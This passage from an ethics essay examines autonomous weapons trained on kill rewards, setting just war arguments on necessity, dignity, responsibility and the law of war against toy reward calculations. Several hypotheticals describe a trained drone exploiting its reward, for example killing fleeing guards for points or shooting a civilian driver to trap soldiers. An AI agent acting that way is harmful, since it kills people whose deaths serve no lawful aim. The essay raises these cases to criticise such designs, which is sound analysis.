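This principle applies as much to the unmanned supply runs that earn Ukrainian units points as it does to weapons, and it sets no standard for how many people a weapon should kill. It does not clearly favour autonomy, because a pilot thousands of kilometres away is already out of physical danger. Autonomy would add protection mainly where jamming forces operators close to the front, or where the danger is psychological. Olsthoorn notes that drone pilots can suffer post-traumatic stress. Belfer Center's *Ethical Imperatives for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* recommends autonomous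 weapons partly to reduce the moral injury caused by watching a target for a long time and then killing him.

Protecting soldiers can also move the danger to civilians. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO lost nobody while about 500 civilians died, and Olsthoorn quotes the ethicist Martin Cook's remark that bombing from lower altitude would have been more precise but more dangerous for pilots. Drones may ease this trade-off, since they can fly low and slowly without risking a crew. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, make the fair distribution of risk the central moral question about autonomous weapons, and conclude that some of them would meet that standard. In their view, lowering total deaths is not enough, because a weapon might do so by placing an unfair share of the danger on people who never agreed to bear it.

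A harder objection is that drones may cause attacks that would not otherwise happen. Olsthoorn points to targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen, countries with which the United States was not at war and where manned aircraft were out of the question. A drone strike may kill fewer civilians than a bomber would, but it kills more than no strike. If this happens often enough, the safer weapon makes the world worse and Strawser's principle no longer applies.

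How often this happens, and why, is less clear. In *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, Di Nucci uses the Obama administration's drone policy to argue that if drones make war easier, the reason may lie in international relations and domestic politics and have little to do with concern for casualties. If he is right, lower risk to soldiers is not to blame for the extra strikes, but they would still happen.

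### Leaving war to machines

Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis go further than Arkin in *The Future of War* (2019). They argue that once autonomous weapons are good enough, only "ethical" ones should fight, and people should not. By "ethical" they mean weapons that follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force.

They start from two predictions, that wars will continue and that governments will go on developing autonomous weapons. They then list human weaknesses much as Arkin does, adding fatigue, which spoils a soldier's aim. The more unusual step, borrowed from the philosopher Joseph Nadeau, runs as follows:

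1. An agent is responsible only if it acts freely.
2. An action is free only if the agent had reasons for it beforehand.
3. People rarely act on reasons they had beforehand, and often invent them afterwards.
4. A robot built on a theorem prover or a neural network always acts on prior reasons.
5. So only robots can act ethically.

The third and fourth steps use different standards for what counts as having a reason. Psychologists have shown that people sometimes make up explanations for what they did, but this does not show that they rarely had reasons. And if the numbers inside a neural network count as the robot's reasons, even when nobody can say what those reasons are, then the activity in a soldier's brain should count as his. The conclusion fails if either standard is applied to both the robot and the soldier.

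The practical case does not depend on this proof. Umbrello and colleagues argue that if engineers can build weapons that tell combatants from non-combatants at least as well as people do, and can program them to follow agreed rules, states should use those weapons and ban the rest. They set aside whether engineers can do this, and call their own analysis "deeply reductive".

That leaves out the hardest part, which is choosing whom to aim at. They write that computerised weapons already hit targets far more accurately than people can, but the articles they cite include ones on Iron Dome, an Israeli system that intercepts rockets, and Arena, a Russian system that protects tanks from incoming missiles. These systems don't have to distinguish civilians from combatants, so their accuracy is very little evidence that machines can choose human targets correctly. Lavender's data on known operatives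 included civil defence workers, and a more precise missile would only have struck a wrongly chosen person more reliably.

Umbrello and colleagues take seriously the worry that cheap, expendable and precise weapons will make wars easier to start. They answer first that such weapons could deter attack, and imagine a state threatening to release a swarm that would "poison your streams, set fire to your farms" and kill the enemy's leaders. No weapon that followed the law of war could carry out that threat against a civilian population, so this kind of deterrence requires the weapons they want to ban. Their other answer, that ethical weapons would not extend a war beyond its original scope, does not address who starts it.

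Umbrello and colleagues' argument is consistent with optimising a weapon to obey a set of rules, with kills as a by-product. They want all parties to agree on those rules, and states that ignore them to face international pressure and sanctions. Their ban would include a weapon that a government had privately trained for kills.

### Lethality as the purpose of an armed force

American officials have recently spoken of lethality as an end in itself. In September 2025, when President Trump signed an order reviving the name Department of War for the Pentagon, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". The title of a memo he issued that March on buying software faster included the words "to Maximize Lethality".

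The Pentagon's written rules on autonomy are more cautious. *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks* (Bain, 2026), a paper from a symposium at the US Army's staff college, cites the department's 2023 directive, which requires AI in weapons to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Lethality is not among these principles, but they don't rule out pursuing it.

States keep armed forces to defeat enemies, and a serious argument for making those forces more lethal is that an enemy who expects to lose will surrender sooner or never attack. Olsthoorn reports the view that the more uneven a war is, the sooner it will end. In the First World War, the poet Robert Graves declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was bathing. On this view, such mercy can prolong a war and so increase the total harm, however decent it feels.

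A more lethal weapon can sometimes save lives by shortening a war. If a war kills 100 people a day for 200 days, 20,000 die. A weapon that doubles the daily toll saves lives only if it ends the war in fewer than 100 days. If the war ends in 80 days, 16,000 die, 4,000 fewer. But if governments that expect short wars fight three of them instead of two long ones, the total rises from 40,000 to 48,000.

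The weapon may also fail to shorten the war. Olsthoorn cites a Pakistani Taliban commander who claimed that each drone strike brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families. He had reason to exaggerate. Still, if each fighter killed is replaced by even one new recruit, enemy deaths can keep rising without bringing the war closer to an end.

A kill reward is a poor way to build this argument into a machine, because the argument depends on lethality ending the fighting early. Suppose ten enemy soldiers would surrender if the agent stopped shooting. At 10 points a kill, the agent would forgo up to 100 points by accepting the surrender. Rewarding victory, as Li, Liu and Gao did in their simulated air fights, would remove that incentive, but an agent can't easily learn from a simulator when a government is ready to make peace. Arkin lists pressure to produce a high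 body count among the causes of war crimes.

Effectiveness also doesn't settle whether a war is just. In *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (Cato Unbound, 2012), Cortright grants that drones distinguish better between civilians and combatants, but calls this secondary to whether to use force at all. A more lethal weapon also helps aggressors win sooner. The argument can justify lethality for a particular side in a particular war, but it is much weaker as support for a general policy on weapons that many states will eventually own.

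### A trial of the comparison

Nobody appears to have tested whether machines would break the rules less often than soldiers. The Belfer Center sensibly proposes that a machine must have a lower error rate than the known rate for people under similar conditions, but for unlawful attacks the human rates are mostly unknown.

The readiness scores that Arkin and colleagues are developing come closest to a suitable test, and they account for the ethical difficulty of each simulated mission. But they measure a weapon against the legal minimum, not against soldiers. Testing trained soldiers on the same missions, with the same sensor data and rules of engagement, would show how the weapon compares with them.

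A useful trial would compare four groups: soldiers alone, soldiers who can accept or reject a machine's proposals, a machine trained mainly on kills, and a machine trained with a heavy penalty for wrongful kills. The second group matters because Arkin wants robots to work beside soldiers, while Umbrello and colleagues want robots to replace them. The missions should include wounded and surrendering fighters, armed civilians and deliberate disguise, and developers should not see them in advance. Military lawyers would then judge each decision without knowing who or what had made it. They would have to count failures to attack lawful targets as well as unlawful attacks, because otherwise a machine that never fired would get the best score.

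The trial would also have to be large. If a machine makes no unlawful attacks in n independent decisions, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it errs less than once in 1,000 decisions would take about 3,000 decisions without an error.

Arkin's case rests on what danger does to soldiers, and soldiers in a simulator are not in danger. Warner and colleagues found that exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, so a simulated trial would probably make soldiers' conduct look better than it is in combat. Armed forces could partly correct for this by playing sensor recordings of real missions to the machine and noting when it would have fired. They would need recordings of whole missions, including those in which soldiers held their fire. The videos that Ukrainian units submit for points would be inadequate,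 because they show only strikes that somebody chose to make and wanted credit for.

A good result would apply only to the kinds of mission in the trial, and only until the enemy changed tactics. Such a trial could not measure whether cheaper and safer weapons lead governments to start more wars. To find that out, historians would have to compare what governments did before and after they acquired the weapons, especially whether they began to strike places they had previously left alone.

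## The case that optimising a machine to kill is wrong even when it works

Suppose that an armed drone obeys its commander, attacks only lawful targets and makes fewer mistakes than well-trained soldiers. Arkin's comparison would then favour using it, but some philosophers would still object on what they call deontological grounds, meaning grounds that would hold even if the drone produced the best possible results. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins describe the best results as achieving a just cause with as few casualties as possible among civilians, one's own troops and the enemy's.

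Enemy casualties are on that list, so a drone that maximises kills cannot produce the best results in this sense, however well it works. This objection is specific to kill rewards. Others apply to any machine that chooses its own targets, whatever reward it was trained on, and some also apply to artillery and bombing.

### Deaths as gains

Just war theory, the branch of ethics that asks when war and killing in war can be right, treats even an enemy soldier's death as a harm that needs a justification. A kill reward treats it as a gain. The objection runs:

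1. A commander may have enemy soldiers killed only when their deaths help to achieve a legitimate military aim.
2. A kill reward is the same for a death that helps and a death that does not.
3. An agent trained on such a reward will therefore tend to kill people even when their deaths achieve nothing.
4. It is wrong to build a weapon with that tendency.

The first premise is the principle of necessity. In Skerker and colleagues' account, it lets soldiers target the enemies they need to kill to seize an objective, and it spares soldiers on both sides from gratuitous violence. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, adds that an attack that endangers no civilians can still be excessive if it gains little or if a less destructive attack would gain as much.

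Suppose a commander sends drones to take a bridge guarded by ten soldiers. In training, the drones earned 50 points for taking a bridge and 10 for each enemy killed. The guards see them coming and run. Letting the guards go earns 50 points, while chasing them down and killing them all earns 150. The guards have not surrendered, so they are still lawful targets, and killing them breaks no orders. If the designers had instead subtracted 2 points for each death, letting the guards go would earn 50 points and killing them would earn 30. The drones would still fight for the bridge if the guards stayed, because taking it would still earn 30 points. A weapon can therefore learn to kill when it has to without being rewarded for deaths.

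The commander may still want the ten dead because they could come back tomorrow. That is a real military reason, and designers could include it by rewarding what the deaths are supposed to achieve, such as holding the bridge for a week. But that reason is stronger at some times than others. A few hours before a ceasefire that ends the war, killing the ten would achieve almost nothing and would still earn 100 points.

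The distinction between intended and foreseen harm supports part of this case. *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022) illustrates the distinction with two bombers. Tim bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. Tom bombs a munitions factory, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. Tom's plan would still succeed if nobody were hurt, but Tim's would not. A kill reward resembles Tim's plan, because the agent gets no reward unless it destroys someone or something.

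However, the rule that condemns Tim protects civilians. Leveringhaus points out that soldiers have no moral claim against intentional attack by the enemy, and that war routinely uses them as instruments. The distinction therefore cannot show that aiming at soldiers' deaths is wrong. It does help to separate aiming at their deaths as a step towards taking the bridge from seeking those deaths for their own sake, and necessity can justify only the first.

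Defenders can answer that the reward is just a training device and that the training itself harms nobody. A fencing coach may count hits while teaching a pupil to defend herself. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) reports Deane Baker's argument that autonomous weapons carry out the intentions of the people who choose to use them. On this view the purpose belongs to those people, who may be defending a hospital.

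This answer is right that a number in a simulator wrongs nobody, but it is weaker once the weapon is in use, because the number has shaped how the weapon behaves. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025), who also wrote *Crimes of Dispassion*, borrow a maxim from the systems theorist Stafford Beer, "the purpose of a system is what it does". If the drones chase every fleeing guard, their commander can't credibly claim that their only purpose is to take bridges. The maxim can also help those who defend the kill reward. If designers start with that reward and then add costs and limits until the drones let the guards go, this objection no longer applies.

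The argument therefore counts against kill rewards only where they affect how a weapon treats people and nobody has corrected the effect. It does not apply to autonomous weapons trained for other goals, or to long-range weapons as such.

### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) object to all autonomous weapons. Strawser also thinks that commanders in a just war must use remotely piloted drones, so the objection does not come from a general dislike of unmanned weapons.

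Their first argument is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so no program can reproduce it. This has little force against a weapon that, by assumption, always chooses its targets correctly. Their second argument applies even then:

1. A killing in war is fully right only if the killer acts for the reasons that make it right.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires.
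3. An autonomous weapon has no such states.
4. So something is morally missing whenever an autonomous weapon kills, even if it kills exactly the people it should.

To support the first premise, they imagine a soldier who enlists because he hates the enemy's race. He follows every rule and kills only lawful targets, but most people would still be uneasy about him. They would be more uneasy about an army that recruited such men as a policy, and fielding autonomous weapons would be a policy too. The concern is old in just war theory. Augustine wrote about the proper state of a soldier's will, and Aquinas quoted him with approval.

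Purves and colleagues accept an odd consequence of their view. A landmine that could recognise and spare civilians would face an objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They answer that the lives it saved could outweigh the objection. They consider it a serious drawback that autonomous weapons do not act for the right reasons, but they do not think this justifies an absolute ban.

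Purves and Jenkins later acknowledged a weakness in the argument in their paper with Skerker. If a machine cannot act for the right reasons, it cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers kill from evil motives, someone who cares about motives should welcome the machines. The argument's force against autonomous weapons therefore depends on why soldiers kill, which is hard to find out.

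The first premise is also open to doubt. Leveringhaus distinguishes two traditions in the ethics of killing. One, which goes back to Aquinas, focuses on the killer's intentions. The other focuses on whether the target has made himself liable to attack, for instance by posing an unjust threat. On the second view, the racist soldier's hatred reflects badly on him but does not change whether he may shoot. This seems the better view of what the soldier owes the person he shoots, who loses the same life whatever the soldier feels, though the first view explains why nobody would want to serve with him.

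The argument applies to every autonomous weapon, so it does not show that kill rewards are especially wrong. A drone trained to protect civilians and one trained to maximise kills both lack beliefs and desires, so both fail in the same way. Comparing the second to a mercenary paid for each corpse would attribute a motive to the drone, contradicting the third premise. A missile is largely exempt because the person who picks its target can have good or bad reasons.

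### Respect for the person killed

A related objection concerns the person being killed. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, argued that the target of an autonomous weapon has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". Peter Asaro makes a similar argument about law. In Skerker and colleagues' summary, he holds that a right such as due process includes a right to ask whether a rule fits one's own case, and to put that question to a human being who can understand it. On this argument, a machine cannot satisfy that right.

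Sparrow bases his version on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's account of the rules of war. Nagel holds that even in war, anyone who intentionally does something to another person must treat him as a person. Sparrow infers that an attacker must recognise what makes someone a fair target, and so must accept that this person might have had a right not to be attacked. A machine cannot do this. If the machine chooses the target, in some sense nobody has decided whether the target should live, and killing him that way is disrespectful.

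Sparrow himself raises the obvious objection. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably does not know whom she will kill, and a landmine kills whoever sets it off. If officers who use these weapons can still respect their targets, so can an officer who launches a drone.

Leveringhaus separates the choice to attack enemy soldiers from the choice of which soldier to kill. A programmer makes the first choice and the drone makes the second. An artillery crew also makes the first choice, but chance decides which soldiers the shell kills. In both cases, a man may die because he was a soldier in the wrong place. Killing in war also usually involves little thought about the value of the victim's life. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots released bombs from 15,000 feet on coordinates that others had given them. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these ways of killing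 violate human dignity, which would be an argument for pacifism, or none of them does.

Schwarz and Renic reject Kevin Jon Heller's comparison of the newer weapons with older ones. Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, had cited the CAPTOR, a naval mine that launches a torpedo, and the practice of firing at a place to find out whether an enemy is there. Schwarz and Renic argue that the newer weapons choose from much broader categories of target with much less human involvement. A soldier who fires at a patch of ground without knowing who is there still understands what it means to kill someone.

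A soldier knows what killing means, but so does the commander who launches a drone. The difference between a drone and an artillery shell is that the drone sorts people by their characteristics. If it sorts them correctly, it is hard to see why leaving the choice of victim to chance would show the victim more respect.

In a second argument, Sparrow accepts that the drone may be a tool, but he says that what counts as respect depends partly on shared understandings. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that are authorised to kill, and concludes that killing people with such robots expresses a similar disrespect, whoever gives the order.

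Sparrow admits that the appeal to convention makes the case much weaker than critics of these weapons might want. Skerker and colleagues add that weapons such as poison gas earned their reputation by causing gratuitous suffering, which a drone firing ordinary bullets need not do. People might also get used to autonomous weapons, and on this account the wrong would then shrink. That is difficult to reconcile with Sparrow's claim that a successful ban would recognise a truth that already existed.

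Sparrow does not discuss kill rewards, but his second argument suggests a specific objection to them. Giving points for dead enemies may express contempt for them, much as taking trophies does, even if it doesn't change who dies. A public scoreboard would be a clearer case of this than a number in training code, which expresses little until people learn about it.

Skerker and colleagues try to show that the victim suffers a wrong without relying on public opinion. They argue as follows:

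1. A soldier has a right not to be killed. He gives it up only to enemy soldiers, who give up the same right to him.
2. He can give it up only to someone capable of having duties, which requires an understanding of the value of human life.
3. A machine cannot have this understanding, because it has no life of its own to value.
4. An officer cannot pass her permission to kill on to a machine that could never have received it.
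5. So an autonomous weapon violates the rights of every soldier it kills.

They compare the officer to an accountant, who may read a client's papers but not send them to another firm. A missile raises no such problem, because the officer chooses the target and the missile only carries out her choice.

They also consider the objection that a weapon must be either a tool or an agent. If it is too simple to follow the rules of war, the officer is killing with a tool and hasn't handed her permission to kill to anyone. If it can follow them, it must have what moral agency requires, and soldiers can give up their right not to be killed by it, as they do with each other. They accept the first half but answer the second by arguing that a machine could follow the rules well, because it sees more and reacts faster, without understanding why the rules matter.

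That is plausible, but it concedes a lot, because the small air-combat networks in published research look much more like tools. Skerker and colleagues also say that soldiers cannot give up their rights to sadistic sociopaths. This has the awkward result that a soldier shot by one in an ordinary battle would suffer a wrong that his comrade, shot by someone else in the same army, would not. Their first premise rests on the disputed view that soldiers on both sides of a war have the same right to kill each other. Even one of the three does not find death by robot more disturbing than death by terrorist.

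Leveringhaus thinks dignity arguments fail, but he also thinks something is lost when no human is there to hold fire. Soldiers have often declined to shoot when they were entitled to, out of pity or mercy, and he thinks killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible. An autonomous weapon will attack once it has selected a target. *Programmed to Obey* (Shereshevsky and Shany, 2025) also argues against autonomous weapons on grounds meant to hold whether or not machines outperform soldiers.

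Heller responds in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that sparing people whom the law allows soldiers to kill is more likely to make war less humane. He adds that soldiers who feel compassion also bring fear, anger and bias to the battlefield. He considers it ethically problematic to reject a weapon that would cause fewer civilian deaths and less unnecessary suffering. Leveringhaus partly agrees, accepting that saving many lives could justify the loss of human agency.

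Mercy also matters to the choice of reward. With a kill reward, the drone forgoes 10 points when it spares a soldier, while a small penalty for each death gives it some incentive to avoid killing. The bridge guards survive if the drone lets them run, even though it feels no pity for them. Leveringhaus's concern applies to all weapons that operate without supervision, and to a lesser extent to high-altitude bombing, where a person still decides to release the bomb.

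### Restraint in the people who run the system

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz are more concerned with organisations that kill systematically than with any single death. They object to an intense form of military planning dominated by calculation, classification and "optimization for the act of elimination", but not to ordinary planning. Rewarding a machine for kills fits that last phrase almost literally.

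Their argument has these steps:

1. People restrain their violence partly because they feel responsible for it and see the victims as human.
2. A system that sorts people into categories and kills them efficiently weakens both feelings.
3. Autonomous weapons make killing more systematic.
4. So using them will wear down restraint, even if every strike follows the rules in force.

For the second step, Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 named three processes that weaken moral inhibitions. Authorisation lets people leave responsibility to those above them. Routinisation breaks the work into small tasks with few moments for moral doubt, and dehumanisation removes the victims from moral concern. Renic and Schwarz find all three in autonomous weapons. Operators defer to a machine they do not understand. The work is divided among people who label data, set parameters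 and supervise, and the target is treated as a statistical pattern.

Renic and Schwarz draw their evidence mostly from earlier wars. For example, officials first justified the American drone programme as a response to confirmed senior terrorists. Standards slipped as strikes became routine, and President Obama later said the machinery had become too easy to use and he had to impose reforms. They also describe Nazi camps, but state that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide.

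The drone programme shows why a perfectly obedient weapon would not answer this objection. If officials widen the category of people who may be killed, the weapon will carry out the wider order just as accurately. Schwarz and Renic's reply to Heller cites a current American example in which a person using a targeting system may have to approve as many as 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each.

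But people chose the targets and fired the weapons in the drone programme and in Vietnam, whose body counts Renic and Schwarz also discuss. These cases are good evidence that systematic killing corrupts judgement, but much weaker evidence that autonomy makes the corruption worse. They also show that having a person fire the weapon does not guarantee restraint.

In his 2025 reply, Heller asks why machines with no concept of the value of life would produce more violence, and objects that Schwarz and Renic assume they would. They had called his confidence in machines an article of faith, and he says the same of their confidence in people. He adds that evidence could at least prove his prediction wrong.

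Elke Schwarz says in an interview with *Tank* that AI weapons have brought "a greater tolerance for violence", but she and other critics have not measured this effect. Researchers with access to military records could test the claim by comparing how many civilian deaths commanders accepted per strike before and after adopting such systems.

Heller is less convincing on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. He argues that this is a problem only if the advice is inaccurate, and that people who ignore accurate advice do harm too. But a machine can accurately apply a category that is too broad, and an operator who has stopped asking whether the people on the list should be there would not notice the mistake.

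The effect on operators may not be simple either. Renic and Schwarz note that dehumanisation in the drone programme happened mainly at the level of policy, while many accounts of the strikes stress how intimate and distressing they were. The article *Conscientious Centaurs* examines how soldiers can become morally "enmeshed" with the machines they work beside. Soldiers who feel implicated in a machine's killing still have moral feeling, and their enmeshment may expose them to moral injury rather than protect them from it.

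This objection applies to any organisation that makes killing routine and measures it in numbers, with or without autonomous weapons. It applies more to kill scores than to kill rewards, because the people who use a weapon may never see its training reward. If their screens show a running kill count, or their superiors use it to compare units, Kelman's processes are much more likely to affect them.

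### Who answers for the deaths

The best-known objection concerns responsibility. Sparrow made it in a 2007 article called *Killer Robots*, and Skerker and colleagues set out its steps, which in shortened form are:

1. Waging war is permissible only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the enemy deaths we cause.
2. We could not justly hold either the programmer or the commander responsible for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes.
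3. We could not hold the weapon responsible either.
4. Nobody else is a plausible candidate.
5. So it is wrong to wage war with autonomous weapons.

Simpson and Müller quote Sparrow's example of an aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The programmers built the aircraft to learn, so they could not predict what it would do. The commander did not order the attack. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. But a machine that could suffer might also have a life worth protecting, in which case sending it to war in place of a soldier would bring no moral gain.

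The objection that nobody would be responsible for a weapon's mistakes is weakest against a weapon that works. Purves and Jenkins have argued that if a weapon never makes a mistake, it is mysterious why the lack of a responsible person should matter. Real weapons do make mistakes, so the question still matters in practice.

Simpson and Müller deny that the gap exists in such cases. They compare the aircraft to a child soldier, who may be too young to bear full responsibility for a killing. The adults who armed and led him are responsible, because they gave a weapon to someone not competent to use it. Leveringhaus similarly argues that commanders know a learning weapon may behave unexpectedly, and impose that risk on others when they launch it. States can also answer for harm that no commander ordered. The United States paid compensation after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without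 permission and killed Afghan civilians. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, holds that in almost all cases somebody is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon.

Somebody also chooses a trained weapon's reward, and that choice can leave an unusually clear record. The robot that fired whenever it was more than 90 per cent sure its target was a fighter did so because of its reward values. Whoever chose those values accepted in advance that it would sometimes fire at people who had almost a one in ten chance of being civilians. An investigator could read this in the training code, but could rarely learn as much about why a frightened soldier fired.

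The record does not settle every question of responsibility. If the Swiss team's training code had the same error as its printed ammunition formula, the people who wrote the code would be easy to find, but they would not have chosen the result. The officer who launches a weapon may also never have seen its reward function, especially if the manufacturer keeps it secret.

Simpson and Müller identify a smaller gap, which concerns only blame. If engineers build a bridge to a reasonable standard and it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, nobody has done anything wrong. The maker of a malaria drug is responsible for the hallucinations it causes in a few patients, but may not be to blame for them. Similarly, a carefully built weapon could kill someone wrongly, and its makers would owe an explanation and perhaps compensation without deserving punishment.

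So the responsibility objection covers all weapons that learn or adapt enough to surprise their makers. It does not cover artillery, because Sparrow thinks a commander can answer for its effects. It also gives no special reason to object to rewarding kills. A documented reward makes it easier to assign responsibility than an undocumented one, whatever behaviour it rewards.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, still considers accountability gaps for targeting mistakes unavoidable. In passages that Heller quotes, she says that armed forces mostly combine people and machines, so the important question is how they work together. When they do work together, blame may fall on the wrong person. Someone who approves 80 targets an hour is easy to identify after a mistake, but the people who set the reward and the pace of work had already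 made most of the decision.

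## Whether the law of war can be written into the objective

Arkin wants weapons that follow the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, as do Umbrello and colleagues. To train such a weapon, an engineer would have to turn the law's rules into rewards and limits. Some rules convert fairly well, but others depend on judgements that nobody has managed to state as a number. Even the simple rules require a weapon to recognise things, such as a surrender, that the published air-combat simulators do not contain.

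### What force is for

In 1868 Russia, Britain, France, Prussia and other states agreed in St Petersburg to ban small explosive bullets. In the preamble to their Declaration, they called weakening the enemy's military forces "the only legitimate object" of states at war. They added that "it is sufficient to disable the greatest possible number of men", and condemned weapons that needlessly worsen the suffering of disabled men or make their death inevitable.

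When the delegates wrote "greatest possible number", they were counting disabled men, dead or alive. A defender of kill rewards could point to the phrase because the delegates were evidently thinking in quantities, but a count of kills leaves out soldiers who surrender. Suppose 30 enemy soldiers hold a village. In one attack six die and 24 surrender, and in another all 30 die. The enemy loses 30 men either way, so both attacks serve the delegates' stated purpose equally well. An agent that earns 10 points per kill scores 60 for the first attack and 300 for the second, because it gets nothing for the 24 prisoners.

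An easy repair on paper is to give the agent 10 points for each soldier out of the fight, however that happens, and deduct 2 for each death. The first attack then scores 288 and the second 240. In practice, the drone would have to detect that a soldier had surrendered, and someone would have to come and take him prisoner.

The preamble states a purpose but does not regulate each shot. Lawyers disagree about whether soldiers must capture an enemy when they could safely do so, and armed forces generally treat an able-bodied enemy who has not surrendered as a lawful target. A kill count is therefore not illegal merely because it ignores capture, but it does not measure the one aim that the delegates thought legitimate.

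### Whom a weapon may attack

The main modern rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Most states have joined it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

The first rule is distinction. Attackers must tell civilians from combatants, and under Article 51 they may never make civilians the object of an attack. Military gain does not excuse a breach, so the rule is a constraint. A penalty would still allow breaches that raise the total reward. If each kill earns 10 points and each civilian death loses 50, an agent can gain 10 by shooting a civilian lorry driver so that his lorry blocks the road, then killing the six soldiers trapped behind it.

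A constraint must be something software can compute, and software can only estimate who is a civilian. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who is in doubt to treat a person as a civilian, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule covers only substantial doubt that remains after the attacker has checked, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. A designer therefore has to choose a threshold, such as 90 per cent certainty, and justify it.

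It is easy to misjudge how certain a system is. Take a town of 1,000 people, 50 of whom are fighters, and a classifier that is right about 95 per cent of the fighters and 95 per cent of the civilians. On average it flags 47.5 of the fighters. It also flags 5 per cent of the 950 civilians, which is another 47.5, so half the people it flags are civilians. If s is the share of fighters in the population and a is the accuracy on both groups, the chance that a flagged person is a fighter is:

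s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a))

With s = 0.05 and a = 0.95 this is 0.5, so half the people flagged are civilians. If half the town were fighters, 95 per cent of the people the same classifier flagged would be fighters. In the original town, with accuracy raised to 99 per cent, about one in six of the people flagged would still be a civilian.

This matters for training because designers choose the simulator's population. Suppose half the simulated people are fighters, a kill earns 10 points and a civilian death loses 50. Firing at a flagged person then earns 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 points on average, so the agent learns to fire. In the real town the same shot would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20 points, but the agent keeps firing because its policy no longer changes.

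Training on a realistic population would help, and so would a second check. If another sensor were just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, both would flag about 45 fighters and two civilians. But mistakes are often related, so both sensors may misclassify a man carrying a long tool at dusk for the same reason.

The categories, and who belongs to them, also change during a war. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a farmer who is a lawful target in the morning can be protected again by the afternoon. Colijn and Podar warn that changes in uniforms or legal definitions can make a trained system less accurate as a conflict goes on.

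Objects can also change status. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carried soldiers before returning to ordinary use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because these are much less likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes. This restriction would also suit existing combat simulators, which mostly model vehicles and aircraft.

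Article 41 protects people who are hors de combat (out of the fight). These are people who are in the attacker's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. This rule is also a constraint, but it would have to forbid some of the shots that a kill reward most encourages. If a simulator awards points only when a target is dead, a badly wounded man is still worth 10 points and is easier to hit than an able-bodied one. To obey the rule, the weapon would have to tell an unconscious man from one lying in cover, perhaps through a thermal camera.

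Article 40 forbids ordering that there be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. This ban on denying quarter cannot be written as a reward term or as a constraint on single shots. The plan to leave nobody alive in the village was unlawful even though each of the 30 deaths might be lawful when taken alone. Designers can still test the whole objective against the article by asking whether an agent trained on that objective would ever stop before the last enemy was dead. An agent trained on a plain kill reward would stop only when the disadvantages of continuing outweighed the reward for the next kill.

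It is unclear whether a court would see such a weapon as a denial of quarter. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violations, including violations of this rule and of the protection of wounded and surrendering fighters. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Rewarding the weapon for disabling enemies and giving it a reliable detector of surrender might in principle remove much of the risk, but the detector would have to work on frightened people trying to give up in smoke, darkness and bad weather.

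### Proportionality has no exchange rate

An attack on a lawful target may still be illegal because of the expected harm to civilians. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks expected to cause incidental civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", and it does not define that advantage by the number of enemy killed.

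With 10 points for a kill and −50 for a civilian death, five kills pay for one civilian. Consider two attacks, each of which would probably kill one civilian:

- Six army clerks are working in a depot far from the front. The attack is worth 60 − 50 = 10 points, so the agent carries it out. Many commanders would think the loss of six clerks too small a gain.
- A crew of two is about to launch a missile at a crowded city. The attack is worth 20 − 50 = −30 points, so the agent holds its fire. Few commanders would call this attack excessive.

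Changing the penalty for a civilian death does not solve the problem, because the agent attacks the missile crew only if the penalty is below 20 and spares the depot only if it is above 60.

Designers could give each target its own value, with perhaps 500 points for a missile launcher and 1 for a clerk. This is an improvement, but the values would sometimes be wrong. Clerks might matter a great deal just before an offensive, and a launcher that has run out of missiles is worth much less than a loaded one.

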